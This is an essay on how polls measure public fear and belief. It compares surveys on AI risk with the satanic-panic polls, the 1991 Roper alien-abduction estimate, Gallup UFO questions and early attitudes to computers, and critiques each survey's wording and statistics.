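Psychologists studied how people judge dangerous technologies long before chatbots existed. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised studies in which people rated hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new or how controllable they were. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. The first, which Slovic called "dread", was higher for hazards that people saw as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the risk. The second was how unknown a hazard seemed, which meant how new it was, how hard to observe and how slow to show its effects.

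The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier ordinary people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' ratings followed expected annual deaths much more closely than the public's did. Slovic didn't conclude that the public was simply wrong, because people can reasonably care whether a risk is voluntary or fairly shared, and death counts don't measure that.

AI as a force in society has several of these qualities. It is new, its largest effects may be decades away, and few people have any say in how companies develop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which is close to Slovic's idea of an uncontrollable hazard. By contrast, a chatbot on one's own phone is familiar and easy to close. This difference would help explain why people expect worse for society than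 for themselves. It explains the age difference less well, because young adults feel more control over AI in their lives than older people do but are more likely to expect harm.

In *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit*, Ali Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people who saw a high risk in something tended to see a low benefit in it, and that both judgements were linked to whether they felt good or bad about it overall. In reality, dangerous technologies tend to be useful, because nobody tolerates a danger that brings no benefit.

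Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson (2000) tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. When people had to answer quickly, the inverse relationship became stronger, as one would expect if they were relying on a general feeling. In a second experiment, participants read about only a technology's benefits or only its risks, and many changed their opinion of the other.

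If the same is true of AI, a poll that finds both more expected harm and less expected benefit may be measuring the same change of mood twice. This is more likely because people usually answer surveys quickly. Gallup's comparison of users and non-users fits the theory well, since non-users have almost no hope and a lot of anxiety. The change over time fits only partly, because young people lost hope and became angrier, but a general turn against AI should also have made them more anxious.

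Polls that ask about benefits and risks separately also show that many people see a lot of both. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A CBS News poll that month found optimism about scientific advances and concern about jobs, though pessimism was stronger overall.

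The totals in other surveys show the minimum overlap between worry and hope. In a May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), 71% said AI companies' aims included medical and scientific advances and 78% said they included replacing workers, so at least 49% must have said both. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers found that 69.5% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% thought it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% must have expected both.

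This doesn't refute Alhakami and Slovic, who described only a tendency. Their participants judged a technology's overall risk and overall benefit, whereas someone who expects AI to cure diseases and eliminate jobs is thinking of two different effects. People probably answer a general question from their overall feeling about the technology and a specific one by thinking about its particular subject.

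Young adults may combine hope and fear more than any other age group. In a May poll, YouGov (2026) found that 45% of under-30s thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for all, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. Under-30s were also more likely than older people to worry about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on. This was an opt-in poll, so bogus respondents could have inflated both results.

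People who expect both benefit and harm from AI have a reason to want its development slowed but not stopped. A majority took this position in the September CBS poll. In the Reuters poll, 55% said slowing development would be good, and 13% said it would be bad.

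## What did polls about satanic cults measure?

The few pollsters who asked Americans about satanism during the scare of the 1980s and early 1990s measured concern about it and willingness to believe accusers. They didn't find out how many people believed the central claim, that a hidden network of cults was abusing and murdering children on a large scale. Investigators looked for that network for years and found no good evidence of it. In a 2022 survey, a third of respondents agreed with something close to the central claim, but there is no earlier figure to show whether belief had grown or shrunk.

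### How the accusations spread

In 1980 a Canadian woman, Michelle Smith, and her psychiatrist, Lawrence Pazder, published *Michelle Remembers*, which described her supposed childhood in a satanic cult in the 1950s. Other adults, typically middle-aged women in therapy, then began to "remember" parents who wore robes and sacrificed babies. From 1983, children at day-care centres told similar stories, often after interviewers asked them leading questions.

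Police officers learned about the cults at seminars. Kenneth Lanning, the FBI's specialist in the sexual victimisation of children, describes a typical programme in *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse* (1992). Over one to three days, instructors covered heavy metal music, role-playing games, teenage suicide, damage to cemeteries and human sacrifice, and linked them all with the word "satanism". They showed newspaper cuttings and recordings of tabloid television as evidence. Since some of the material was true (teenagers did spray pentagrams on walls), many officers assumed that the rest was too.

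Two researchers at Texas A&M University questioned 153 police officers who had attended such a seminar or subscribed to a newsletter on cult crime. The consensus was that satanism caused one in ten homicides and one in three teenage suicides. The United States had more than 20,000 homicides a year at the time, so one in ten would be more than 2,000. But these officers had chosen to study the subject or been sent to, so their answers are better evidence of what the seminars taught than of what police in general thought.

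In 1988, people in 19.8 million homes watched Geraldo Rivera's television programme on "Satan's underground", according to *Satanism*, a Los Angeles Times article (Johnson and Padilla, 1991). Four states passed laws against violence during religious rituals. A Los Angeles County commission distributed 7,500 copies of a handbook that said nobody found any remains because the cults ate them, cremated them or kept the bones for magic, which meant that a lack of bodies could never count against the theory.

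Some prosecutors used *Michelle Remembers* as a guide. The best-known case, against the owners and staff of the McMartin preschool in California, lasted seven years and ended without a conviction. It cost taxpayers $15 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds No Proof of Child Abuse by Satanists*. In another case, a couple served 21 years in prison on false charges. Paul Ingram, a sheriff's deputy in Washington state, received a 20-year sentence after two relatives described rituals in which two dozen babies died. He had pleaded guilty to six rapes, but the sociologist Richard Ofshe found him so suggestible that he also confessed to a crime Ofshe had made up.

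### The polls of 1989 and 1994

In 1989 a polling unit at Texas A&M telephoned 1,000 Texans. Johnson and Padilla report that nearly 80% were worried about satanism and believed it had become more common since the mid-1980s. This is a journalistic paraphrase, possibly of two separate questions, so the result is less precise than it looks.

Even if respondents meant what they said, they could agree without believing in murderous cults. "Satanism" could mean the Church of Satan, a small organisation founded in 1966 that nobody had linked to crime, or teenagers who wore pentagrams to annoy their parents. Someone who had noticed more graffiti, or only more television programmes on the subject, could reasonably say that satanism had increased. The answers also don't show whether concern about satanism was growing.

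A 1994 survey by the magazine Redbook is usually reported as finding that 70% of respondents believed at least some people who claimed to recall cult abuse. That wording is also a paraphrase, and "at least some" is very easy to satisfy. Thousands of people said they were survivors, and a respondent who thought 99% of them were mistaken would still count among the 70%.

A little arithmetic shows how low the bar is. Suppose a sceptic gives each of 1,000 unrelated accusers only a 1% chance of being right. The chance that at least one of them is right is then

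1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99996

so even this sceptic should say yes. The calculation depends on the word "unrelated". If the accusers got their stories from the same books, television programmes and therapists, they could easily all be wrong together. But a respondent who had never considered that possibility could accept "at least some" as a matter of common sense.

It's also unclear what people meant when they said they believed an accuser. In 1991 a jury in Orange County, California, heard two women accuse their elderly mother of belonging to a cult that murdered children. The jury found in the women's favour but awarded no money. A supporter celebrated that somebody had believed them, but some jurors said they believed only that the women had been abused, not that satanists were involved. A pollster would have had to ask about abuse and satanists separately. Lanning, the FBI's best-known sceptic,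 thought that most people who alleged ritual abuse had been victims of some kind of abuse or trauma, so Redbook could have counted him as a believer, depending on the wording of its question.

Pew has asked its question about AI six times, but nobody appears to have repeated either of these questions. The 80% from 1989 and the 70% from 1994 can't be read as a decline, because the first question was about satanism in Texas and the second was about whether accusers were honest or accurate.

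People's actions give some idea of how strongly they believed in the cults. The sociologist Jeffrey Victor counted 33 local "rumor panics" in 24 states in the late 1980s. In one Kentucky county, parents kept their children home from school because of a rumour that satanists planned to kidnap those with blond hair and blue eyes. In Jamestown, New York, scores of people armed themselves with clubs and searched the woods. Some people clearly believed enough to act, but we can't infer from these episodes what share of the country agreed with them.

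### What the investigators looked for

Lanning first heard stories of satanic abuse in 1983 and 1984 and tended to believe them, but he changed his mind as they accumulated. By 1991 he had advised police on more than 300 cases. Hundreds of accusers were describing thousands of offenders who had killed tens of thousands of people, yet police had little or no evidence to corroborate their accounts. Investigators had used aircraft with heat-seeking equipment to look for mass graves and found none.

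In his guide, Lanning defines a satanic murder as one that two or more people plan rationally, mainly to carry out a satanic ritual that requires it. He couldn't identify a single documented case in the United States. This narrow definition leaves out lone killers, psychotic people who hear Satan's voice and murderers who draw a pentagram at the scene, and Lanning acknowledges several murders by people with some involvement in satanism. But the definition fits the allegation that needed testing, which was about organised groups.

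He admits he couldn't prove that no such cult existed, but he argues that a large conspiracy should leave traces because members make mistakes, quarrel, boast, or confess in exchange for a lighter sentence. He cites Matamoros, Mexico, where police did uncover murders by a cult in 1989. If each killing had only a 1% chance of leading police to solid evidence, the chance that 1,000 killings would produce none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Believers could avoid this conclusion only by supposing that something hid all the evidence at once, such as satanists inside the police, and some did.

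Lanning relied on cases that reached him. For *Characteristics and Sources of Allegations of Ritualistic Child Abuse*, a 1994 report to a federal agency, Goodman, Qin and colleagues instead surveyed professionals across the country. They sent postcards to psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers, and separately to prosecutors, social services and police, asking whether they had encountered relevant cases. Those who had were then sent a detailed questionnaire asking for evidence.

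| | Clinicians | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Postcards sent | 19,272 | 21,605 |
| Valid replies | 6,910 (36%) | 4,655 (22%) |
| Had met a ritual or religion-related case | 2,136 (31%) | 1,079 (23%) |
| Valid detailed questionnaires | 720 | 266 |
| Ritual cases described in detail | 1,061 | 412 |

The "religion-related" abuse in the third row included sexual abuse by priests, parents who refused medical care for a sick child and parents who beat a child to drive out the devil. Mother Jones' *Devil's Advocates* (1993), an article about satanic memories, reported that 30% of some 2,700 psychologists had treated "ritual- or religion-related abuse". In the full survey of clinicians, only 13% had seen an adult who claimed to have survived ritual abuse, and 11% had seen a case involving a child.

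Respondents to the two surveys reported more than 12,000 accusations, according to Deseret News' *Study finds little proof of satanic abuse* (1994). Most clinicians who had seen any case had seen one or two, but 1.4% of them, about 30 people, reported more than a hundred each, which must add up to over 3,000 cases. Goodman and colleagues conclude that a very small group of clinicians produced most of the reports of ritual abuse.

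Of the 674 ritual cases in which an adult recalled childhood abuse, a third included claims of cannibalism, and 28% (about 190) included claims that babies were bred for sacrifice. Crimes like these should leave evidence, but most clinicians could cite only what their patients said or did. A few mentioned scars, though nobody had established who or what had caused them. The researchers found no hard evidence of cults that passed their practices down through generations and sexually abused children. They did find a few crimes with satanic or ritual elements, committed by one or two people. In one case, a man and a woman were convicted of sexually abusing two victims whom they had taken to a desert and frightened with animal bones.

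The religion-related cases work as a control group. Respondents described confessions, convictions, hospital treatment and dead children in those cases, which suggests that the lack of proof for satanic cults wasn't simply the result of a bad questionnaire. The low response rates probably didn't hide much proof either, because a clinician who had proof of a murderous cult would have had every reason to report it. The low response rates are more of a problem for the percentages. Professionals who had never met such a case may have thrown the postcard away, which would make the cases look more common than they were.

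Despite the weak evidence, the professionals overwhelmingly believed the accusations. Among the adult cases that Goodman and colleagues analysed for repressed memories, clinicians were more likely to accept the ritual elements when the story was more bizarre, but not when there was more evidence for them. A later article, *Repressed Memories Ritualistic and Religion Related Child Abuse* (Goodman, Bottoms and Shaver, 1998), suggests that some clinicians accepted false memories and even helped to create them. Professional training evidently did not prevent these mistakes, and a poll of these experts would have been at least as misleading as a poll of the public.

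The researchers also tested whether children could have invented the stories. They interviewed children aged 3 to 16 about the devil, horror films and religious symbols. None showed any knowledge of satanic sexual abuse, but many knew of related ideas, such as animal sacrifice and drinking blood. Children were therefore unlikely to have made up such accusations by themselves, though the researchers left open the possibility that an adult's suggestive questions had led them to combine these ideas. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't ask directly about satanic abuse, so some children may have known more than they showed.

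### A third of Americans in 2022

The survey that Klofstad and colleagues ran in May and June 2022 is much more useful for measuring belief, because it put specific accusations to people. Respondents rated seven statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Uscinski and Klofstad, two of the researchers, published the results by party for five of them:

| Statement (shortened) | All (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
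|---|---|---|---|
| Satanic cults secretly abuse thousands of children a year | 33 | 36 | 34 |
| Government and Hollywood elites run a massive child sex trafficking racket | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| A secret "gay agenda" aims to convert young people | 28 | 39 | 25 |
| Disney "grooms" children into sexualised lifestyles | 26 | 36 | 23 |
| Satanic ritual sex abuse is widespread in the US | 25 | 26 | 29 |

A "yes" to the first statement commits a person to much more than a "yes" did in 1989 or 1994. The person must accept that cults exist, that they secretly abuse children and that they have thousands of victims every year. Even so, at least 8% of respondents agreed with it without agreeing that such abuse is widespread. Those answers can be consistent, because the United States has more than 70 million children, so 10,000 victims a year would be fewer than one in 7,000.

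Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to believe in the cults. They differed on Disney and the "gay agenda", which conservative politicians and commentators had been talking about that year. Klofstad and colleagues modeled which traits went with agreement across all seven statements. Hostility to the political establishment was the strongest predictor, followed by a belief that America has become too soft and feminine, and distrust of experts. Party and ideology accounted for about 2% of the variation that the model explained, and personality traits such as paranoia for 21%. Older people were less likely to agree, as were people who knew more science or got more of their news from newspapers, radio and television.

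The 33% figure may be too high. The sample was opt-in, and all seven statements made an accusation, so a tendency to agree with any statement would push every figure up. In addition, 13% of respondents said they had committed violence for a political cause in the previous 12 months, which looks implausible because it would mean more than 30 million people in a country of about 260 million adults. Those who reported violence were also more likely to believe the satanic accusations. Some of them may have been bogus respondents posing as young people, which could also explain part of the age difference.

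If a tenth of the sample agreed with everything regardless of what they believed, the share of believers among the rest would be (33 − 10) / 90, or about 26%. That share would be zero only if a third of the sample answered this way. Klofstad and colleagues argue that their figures are accurate, partly because embarrassment makes people hide such beliefs and other surveys with various sampling methods found similar levels. In one, 22% agreed that a global network tortures and sexually abuses children in satanic rituals. In another, 16% agreed that Satan-worshipping paedophiles control the government, media and finance. The true share who believe in abusive satanic cults is probably below a third, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

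The same survey included a question that could suggest its own answer. The researchers told respondents that some groups put the number of American children who are victims of sex trafficking at around 300,000, then asked whether the true number was higher, lower or about the same. They chose this figure because members of Congress had repeated it, although fact-checkers had found it to be grossly exaggerated. Of the respondents, 60% said the true number was about the same or higher. Some had surely heard the claim before, but others may have had no idea and trusted the only number they were given.

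### Did the belief fade and return?

Polls can't show whether the public stopped believing in satanic cults and then started again. That would require measuring belief at least three times, and the first usable measurement dates from about thirty years after the satanic panic peaked. Reason's *The Satanic Panic Is Back, and It's Bipartisan*, a magazine article about the 2022 survey, says that the panic seemed to subside for a few decades and is now "in full swing again". It is well documented that by the mid-1990s prosecutions were failing, journalists had become sceptical, and former patients and their families were suing therapists, but this is evidence about courts, newsrooms and clinics rather than public belief.

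The 33% therefore fits several histories of the belief. Belief may have risen in the 1980s, fallen in the 1990s and risen again. It may have stayed at around a quarter or a third the whole time, while officials and reporters lost interest. It may even have been common before 1980, in which case *Michelle Remembers* added details to something people already half believed. Klofstad and colleagues take the second and third possibilities seriously, and the polls rule out neither.

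Only one of their seven statements, the one about elites and child trafficking, has earlier results. Agreement was 35% in 2020, 34% in 2021 and 30% in 2022. So agreement didn't rise in the year when politicians' accusations became prominent, and it may have fallen slightly. That is some evidence against a sudden return of the panic among the public, though three years is a short period and the statement doesn't mention Satan.

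The 2020 and 2021 figures come from *Have Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Increased over Time?* (2022), a larger study by Joseph Uscinski, Adam Enders and others. They compared repeated polls on 46 conspiracy theories in the United States, in some cases over half a century, and found no systematic increase in belief. They also found no systematic increase in six European countries, or in Americans' general tendency to see conspiracies behind events, which they measured between 2012 and 2021. Particular theories can still gain believers, and the study has no data on belief in satanic cults in the 1980s, when nobody asked the right question. But its results make a steady level of belief more plausible than the headlines suggest. If belief in the cults was fairly steady too, the damage of the 1980s came less from a surge in believers than from how many believers were therapists, police officers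 and prosecutors who could act on it.

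## How did a survey produce millions of alien abductions?

In 1992 three authors announced that one American adult in fifty, or 3.7 million people, might have been through an alien abduction. Their evidence was a national survey that, unlike the polls about satanism, never mentioned its subject. It asked about odd but fairly common experiences, such as waking up unable to move, and the authors counted anyone who reported at least four out of five of these as a probable abductee.

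### What the interviewers asked

Budd Hopkins, a painter and sculptor, and David Jacobs, a historian at Temple University, had spent years collecting accounts of abduction, often using hypnosis. In a typical account, small grey beings float a person out of bed and into a spacecraft, examine the person and take eggs or sperm. Hopkins and Jacobs wrote up the survey with the sociologist Ron Westrum in a report called *Unusual Personal Experiences*.

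The businessman Robert Bigelow and a sponsor who asked to stay anonymous paid for the survey, according to Posner (1992), in *The Roper Organization Survey on "Unusual Personal Experiences"*. Bigelow's company published the report and mailed it to nearly 100,000 psychiatrists, psychologists and other mental health professionals. In the introduction, the Harvard psychiatrist John Mack urged clinicians to learn the signs of an abduction. A therapist who took this advice might suspect an abduction in any patient who had woken up paralysed.

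The polling firm Roper added the questions to its regular home interviews between July and September 1991. *Abduction by Aliens or Sleep Paralysis?* (Blackmore, 1998) describes how 5,947 adults looked at a card listing eleven experiences and said whether each had happened to them more than twice, once or twice, or never. 14% reported feeling that they had left their body, 11% reported seeing a ghost and 7% reported seeing a UFO, but none of those answers counted towards an abduction. The five "indicators" that did count appear below, next to the results of a smaller repeat in New Jersey in 1993, reported in *Measuring The Prevalence of False Memories* (Goertzel, 1994).

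| Indicator (shortened) | US, 1991 (%) | New Jersey, 1993 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waking up paralysed with a sense of a strange presence in the room | 18 | 25 |
| Being apparently lost for an hour or more, without remembering why or where | 13 | 17 |
| Feeling that you were flying through the air, without knowing why or how | 10 | 12 |
| Seeing unusual lights in a room without knowing the cause | 8 | 13 |
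| Finding puzzling scars that nobody remembers you getting | 8 | 18 |
| Four or five of these | 2 | 3.4 |

The card also included a trap question about whether people remembered hearing or seeing the word "TRONDANT" and knowing that it had a secret meaning for them. The word was nonsense, and the researchers threw out the answers of the 1% who said yes.

Hopkins and Jacobs didn't simply ask people whether aliens had abducted them, because they believed that few abductees consciously remember the event and that fewer still would admit it to an interviewer. This would make sense if abductions happen and people forget them, but it also meant that the survey couldn't test whether abductions happen.

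### From 119 people to 3.7 million

Of the 5,947 respondents, 119 reported four or five of the indicators. The rest of the calculation takes two lines:

119 / 5,947 = 0.020, or 2%

0.020 × 185,000,000 adults = 3,700,000

Each respondent therefore represented about 31,000 Americans, so 16 people who misread the card would have added about half a million abductees. Sampling error does not explain the high estimate, since the formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of 0.36 percentage points, or a range of 3.0 to 4.4 million. Blackmore accepts that about 2% of Americans would have reported these experiences.

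What the survey lacks is any link between the experiences and abduction. The only justification Blackmore found in the report is that Hopkins and Jacobs had worked with nearly 500 abductees over 17 years and noticed that many of them described these experiences. Even if all 500 stories were true, this would show only that abductees tend to have the indicators. To infer abduction from the indicators, the authors also needed to know how many other people have them. The share that such a survey counts as abductees is

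measured share = r × s + (1 − r) × f

where r is the share of people whom aliens really abducted, s is the share of abductees who report at least four indicators, and f is the share of everyone else who does. Suppose that aliens had abducted one adult in 100,000, that every one of them reported four indicators, and that 2% of everyone else did too. The survey would still find 2%, but only about one in 2,000 of the people it counted would be a real abductee. If r is zero, the measured share is simply f. A test that correctly clears 98% of people who have never met an alien will still produce 3.7 million abductees from a population of 185 million.

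### Where could a 2% error come from?

If the five experiences were unrelated, about 4 people (0.07% of the sample) would have reported four of them, based on multiplying the percentages in the table. In fact, 119 people did, so the same people tended to say yes repeatedly. Abduction would explain that, but so would anything else that leads one person to say yes to several of the questions.

Careless or overly agreeable respondents are one possible explanation, as they are in today's opt-in polls. The nonsense word TRONDANT caught some of them, but how many it missed depends on how tempting it was. Suppose first that careless people had a 50% chance of saying yes to each question, including the one about TRONDANT. They would then have made up 2% of the sample. Half of them would have been caught, and 3 in 16 of the rest would have reported four or more indicators by chance. That gives 0.19%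 of the sample, or 11 people, which is far too few.

But agreeing that you once found a puzzling scar is much easier than agreeing that a strange word has a secret meaning for you. If agreeable people said yes to the word 25% of the time and to each indicator 80% of the time, the 1% whom the trap caught would imply another 3% whom it missed. About 74% of those missed would have reported at least four indicators, and they alone would make up 2.2% of the sample, or 4.1 million adults. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The trap reduced the error, but an unknown amount remained, possibly as much as the whole result.

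Asking people directly about alien contact doesn't remove the problem either. Levin (2012) cites an ABC News/Washington Post poll from May 1994 in which 0.5% of respondents said they had personally had contact with aliens. That would be more than 900,000 people in a population of 185 million adults, but 0.5% is only half the share who accepted TRONDANT.

### Sleep paralysis

Most of the 119 probably answered honestly and carefully. The most common indicator has a well-known psychological explanation, sleep paralysis, in which a person who is waking up or falling asleep is aware of the bedroom but can't move. Baker (1992), in *Alien Abduction or Alien Productions?*, explains that the brain can't switch instantly from dreaming to waking, so people see and hear dream images in their real surroundings. They may sense an intruder, feel a weight on their chest, hear buzzing or footsteps, and see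 lights. Medieval Europeans blamed demons, and people in Newfoundland blamed the "Old Hag". Blackmore suggests aliens are the modern version, supplied by books and television.

Sleep paralysis is common enough to account for the 18%. Baker cites studies in which between 8% and 41% of people had experienced it, and Blackmore lists others with rates from 21% in Canada to 62% in Newfoundland. A sense of an intruder is common too. Ipsos' *Many Americans believe in the supernatural, UFOs* (2023) reports that 28% of Americans had at some point woken up sensing a strange presence in the room.

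The wording may have raised the figure further. The item asked about paralysis and a presence together, and the combination can't happen more often than either part. But Goertzel describes a University of Oregon experiment in which Robyn Dawes and Matthew Mulford found that people recalled more unusual events when a question combined the two than when it asked about only one. The added detail apparently made it easier to form a false memory.

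Sleep paralysis explains the first indicator better than it explains why 2% of people reported four or more. If everyone who saw lights in a room did so during sleep paralysis, and the other experiences were unrelated, about 15 people would have reported at least four indicators. The number would be higher if the feeling of flying also came from dreams on the edge of sleep, and everyone who saw the lights had experienced both paralysis and flying. They would then need only a puzzling scar or a lost hour to reach four indicators, and about 95 people would qualify. That is an extreme assumption, so sleep can account for much of the 2% only if these experiences are very closely linked.

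### What did the five indicators have in common?

Goertzel's research-methods class at Rutgers University repeated the survey with 697 people in southwestern New Jersey to look for a broader explanation. The students began with random telephone interviews but found these too difficult, so they added friends and relatives to the sample. The results can't represent New Jersey or the country, but they can still show which answers tend to go together.

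The five indicators were fairly consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability shows that the questions measure something in common, but not that they measure abduction. Researchers usually establish a test's validity by comparing its results with known cases, as when they compare aptitude scores with later grades. That was impossible here because there were no confirmed abductees.

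Goertzel therefore added three experiences unrelated to UFOs, including a visit from a dead relative and a correct premonition that something bad was happening to someone. If the indicators measured abduction, they should have correlated more strongly with UFO sightings than with premonitions. But their correlation was 0.37 with premonitions, 0.31 with visits from dead relatives and only 0.21 with seeing a UFO. A statistical analysis showed a single factor behind all the items and gave no reason to separate the "abduction" ones from the rest.

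He concluded that the questions measured a tendency to form false memories. This goes further than his evidence, since the class didn't check whether any of the memories were false, and someone who sleeps badly could truthfully report several of the experiences. But this gap in his evidence doesn't make the questions a valid test of abduction, and his results still count heavily against the authors' interpretation.

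Blackmore tested that interpretation another way, reasoning that people who had really been abducted by aliens should know what aliens look like, even if they couldn't consciously remember the event. In Bristol, she read an abduction story with the details left out to 126 schoolchildren and 224 undergraduates, then asked them to fill in the gaps. Those who reported more of the indicators didn't give more of the standard answers about aliens (the correlations were −0.03 for the children and 0.07 for the students). Among the students, those who watched more television did tend to give more of the standard answers (a correlation of 0.20).

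Blackmore concluded that the claim of 3.7 million abductions was false, but her test was too weak to establish that. Two percent of the students she analysed would be only about four people, and four abductees who knew slightly more than average about aliens would hardly change a correlation. She also left out the questions about scars and missing time. But she did show that the indicators are common among people with no special knowledge of aliens.

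The respondents' ages supported the same conclusion. Nearly all the indicators became less common with age, especially after 44, although older people have had more years to be abducted. The authors suggested that people forget. Philip Klass, a critic of UFO reports whom Posner quotes, replied that forgetful people should report more unexplained scars, but older respondents reported fewer. He thought younger people had simply seen more films and programmes about UFOs.

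### The authors' reply

Jacobs later defended the estimate more cautiously. In *A Brief History of Abduction Research* (Jacobs, 2009), he wrote that "as many as 2%" of Americans might have had such experiences, although it was impossible to know without investigating individuals. He mentioned that a few researchers had criticised the methods, but didn't answer their criticisms. He argued that, whatever the poll showed, thousands of people had contacted investigators on their own.

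That is a different kind of evidence, and it can't justify the estimate. Even 10,000 callers would be fewer than 3 for every 1,000 estimated abductees. Investigators also often obtained the details through hypnosis, which can create memories as well as retrieve them. Jacobs wrote that the number of abductees showed no sign of falling, but Goertzel notes that the indicators had declined when the survey was repeated in 1998.

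The survey's defenders have a better case when they argue that sleep paralysis can't explain every abduction report. Hopkins (2005) called that explanation "impossibly simple". Some people report being abducted from cars or in daylight. In a study by the psychologist Nicholas Spanos and colleagues that Blackmore cites, almost 60% of the most intense UFO experiences were related to sleep, but about 40% were not. Researchers have also generally found that people who report abductions are not mentally ill. But these findings concern people who say that aliens took them, which the 119 respondents had not said.

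Hopkins later helped develop a more elaborate test. Davis, Donderi and Hopkins (2013), in *The UFO Abduction Syndrome*, gave 608 true-or-false questions to 52 self-reported abductees, 75 other people and 26 volunteers who pretended to be abductees. The pretenders scored higher on the abduction profile than the people they were imitating. A set of 65 questions sorted all 153 participants into the right groups. But a computer choosing from 608 questions can easily find a set that fits only 153 people by luck, so the test needed checking on new participants. The researchers acknowledge that the test can only show whether someone resembles people who tell these stories, and that it takes other evidence to establish whether a story is true.

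Other writers were less careful with the survey's findings than the original report, which said that one adult in fifty "may have had" abduction experiences. A decade later, Gow et al. (2002) wrote that at least 2% of Americans "claim to have had a UFO experience". This is probably the Roper figure. If so, Gow et al. presented an inference about people who had made no such claim as a count of people who had.

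### Belief in alien visitors

Many more people say that aliens have visited Earth, which is a separate question. Until 2005, Gallup asked whether people believed that extraterrestrial beings had visited Earth in the past, and let them answer "not sure". Since 2019, it has asked whether some UFOs have been alien spacecraft or whether human activity and natural phenomena can explain all of them.

| Year | Subject of Gallup's question | Aliens (%) | Not aliens (%) | Unsure or no opinion (%) |
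|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Visits in the past | 27 | 41 | 32 |
| 2001 | Visits in the past | 33 | 38 | 29 |
| 2005 | Visits in the past | 24 | 51 | 25 |
| 2019 | UFOs as alien spacecraft | 33 | 60 | 7 |
| 2021 | UFOs as alien spacecraft | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| 2026 | UFOs as alien spacecraft | 37 | 49 | 13 |

Belief rose by 6 points between 1990 and 2001, then fell by 9 points over the next four years, according to Gallup. The next figure in the column is higher, but the question had changed and no longer offered "not sure" as an answer, so the higher figure doesn't show that belief rose.

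The 8-point increase from 2019 to 2021 is a real trend on a single question, and it came while newspapers were covering leaked Navy footage of unidentified objects. Gallup's *Larger Minority in U.S. Says Some UFOs Are Alien Spacecraft* (2021) notes that the Navy had confirmed the footage was authentic, but the Defense Department had never suggested it showed alien visitors. An official report listed airborne clutter, atmospheric effects and secret aircraft among the likely explanations. People had better evidence that pilots saw things they couldn't identify, but not that aliens had visited. Belief rose by 10 points among college graduates, possibly because they follow the news more closely.

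Belief has not kept rising with the publicity. *Americans Still Skeptical That UFOs Are Aliens* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 37% thought some UFOs were alien spacecraft in July 2026, two months after the Pentagon began to release its UFO files, down from 41% in an earlier poll. That drop could be chance if each poll had about 1,000 respondents. Scientific American instead emphasised that scepticism had fallen since 2019, which is also correct, though almost all of the fall had happened by 2021. *Belief in alien visits to Earth is spiralling out of control* (Milligan, 2024) relied on a different series, in which the share who thought UFOs were likely proof of alien life rose from 20% in 1996 to 34% in 2022. Gallup's figures have both risen and fallen, which fits poorly with that title.

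Young people are not consistently the most willing to believe. *Americans' Belief in Psychic and Paranormal Phenomena Is up Over Last Decade* (Newport and Strausberg, 2001) found that 48% of 18- to 29-year-olds believed aliens had visited Earth in the past, compared with 29% of people aged 50 and over. By 2026, adults under 30 were among the groups most sceptical that UFOs are alien spacecraft. The questions differ, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

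The level of belief also depends on the answers offered. YouGov's *Half of Americans believe aliens have visited Earth* reports that 47% chose "definitely" or "probably". The Christian Science Monitor's *More than one third of Americans believe aliens have visited Earth* describes a 2012 survey that let people say they weren't sure. In that survey, 36% said yes and 48% said they weren't sure.

Other UFO questions don't measure belief in aliens or encounters with them. In Gallup polls from 1973 to 2019, between 47% and 57% said UFOs were "something real" rather than just people's imagination. Someone who thought they were drones or military aircraft could give that answer. In 2026, 78% said the government knew more about UFOs than it was telling. At least 41% of Americans must therefore believe this without saying that UFOs are alien spacecraft.

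Gallup also asks people whether they have ever seen something they thought was a UFO. In 2026, 17% had, and 61% of them believed that some UFOs are alien spacecraft, compared with 33% of everyone else. Believers who had seen one were therefore about 10% of all adults (0.17 × 0.61), while 37% of all adults held the belief. About three quarters of believers must have got the idea from something other than a sighting of their own.

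## What happened after earlier polls showed fear of a technology?

In four earlier cases, high or rising worry did not show what would happen later. The share of American high-school seniors who said they worried at least sometimes about nuclear war fell from 69% in the spring of 1986 to 20% in 1995. Americans' support for nuclear power fell for decades and then mostly recovered. Europeans' dislike of genetically modified food grew stronger and led to laws restricting it. Worry about the year-2000 computer fault mostly disappeared before anyone knew whether the repairs had worked.

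### Computers and automation

Robert Lee surveyed American adults in 1963, when most had never used a computer, and published the results in 1970. He found two beliefs, that the computer is a beneficial tool and that it is an awesome thinking machine. The beliefs were independent, so whether someone held one revealed little about whether they held the other. A later article, *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, describes people as regarding computers "as either" one or the other, as if each person held only one of the beliefs. But a person could score high on both, much as many Americans now expect both great benefits and serious harm from AI.

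Later surveys asked about specific harms. In *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), published in the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing, 92% of adults agreed that a person can't escape the influence of computers. More than a third thought computers dehumanise society to some extent, but only about a quarter thought they take more jobs than they create. An Australian survey some years later found much concern about jobs, dehumanisation and control. The article about it suggested that attitudes might have changed since Lee's study, and warned that such attitudes could become a barrier to computers around the world. The surveys were done in different countries and asked different questions, so they can't show that worry had risen.

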